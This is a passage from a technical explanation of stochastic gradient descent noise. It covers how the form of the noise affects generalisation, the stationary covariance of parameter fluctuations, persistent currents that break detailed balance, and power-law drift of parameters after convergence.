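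The form of the noise also matters. HaoChen and colleagues trained a VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with large batches. Adding label noise improved validation results by about 15%, matching small-batch training, while Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions gave only about 2% even after they tuned its size. Label noise weakens as tr G falls, and the parameters tend to move to where it is weaker. This Gaussian noise has the same strength at all parameter values, so it lacks this effect.

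Ordinary minibatch noise may have no fixed penalty, because its covariance C depends on the residuals as well as on J, so the weight on each eigenvalue changes as the parameters move. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever, which would be impossible if it were steadily lowering any single function.

### Persistent currents

Fluctuations can also circulate when J is fixed. For a general noise covariance Σ, the stationary equation is GC + CG = ηΣ/B. Written in the eigenvectors of G, its solution is

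C_ij = (η/B) Σ_ij/(μ_i + μ_j).

If G and Σ have the same eigenvectors, the off-diagonal entries are zero and the parameters fluctuate independently along each eigenvector. If not, the noise tends to push the parameters along two eigenvectors at once. Suppose a push moves the parameters from the minimum to (1, 1), and the pull back is much faster in the first coordinate. The parameters then return through (0, 1). After a push to (−1, −1), they return through (0, −1). Both paths turn anticlockwise around the minimum. Over many steps, the parameters keep circulating even though their distribution stays the same. Physicists call such a flow a persistent current and say that the system breaks detailed balance.

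Adding a third training example with x = 2 and target 8 to the linearised running example produces a current. No straight line fits all three points, and the best one leaves residuals of −0.5, 1 and −0.5. With a batch of one and small η, the decoupling approximation predicts a variance of 0.25η in every direction in the row space of J, but the true variance ranges from 0.15η to 0.23η. The parameters circulate because G and Σ have different eigenvectors. The average output variance is 0.92η. Arpit's formula for SGD noise relies on the same approximation and gives 1.08η.

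*Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* examines the size of these effects in linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noisy targets. They are strongest when there are only slightly more examples than weights. Ignoring the current gives a reasonable estimate of C when there are at least twice as many examples as weights, but the variance is nearly equal in all directions only when there are about 100 times as many. The simple result C = (ηs²/(2B))Π therefore describes fresh label noise much better than the fluctuations that fixed errors cause in a moderately sized dataset.

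Momentum can create currents even if G and Σ have the same eigenvectors. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, resumed training five convolutional networks that had converged on ImageNet. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, and the squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of steps for all ten epochs. They model SGD with momentum as a particle with a position and a velocity, subject to friction and random forces. For linear regression, they solve the model exactly, assuming that the noise and the curvature share eigenvectors. The current then flows between position and velocity, and the parameters oscillate along each eigenvector. They attribute the power law to many such oscillations at different frequencies, and report that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet matched the theory's predictions qualitatively and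 quantitatively.

The squared distance travelled can follow a power law in time even without momentum. Suppose the noise covariance is proportional to G and the eigenvalues of G fall as k^(−b), with b above 1. After t steps, the fluctuations have reached their full variance only along eigenvectors with eigenvalues above roughly 1/(ηt). The number of these eigenvectors grows as t^(1/b), and so does the squared distance. In a network with many small eigenvalues, the parameters can therefore keep moving away from a converged solution for a very long time, even though the fluctuations along each eigenvector are bounded.
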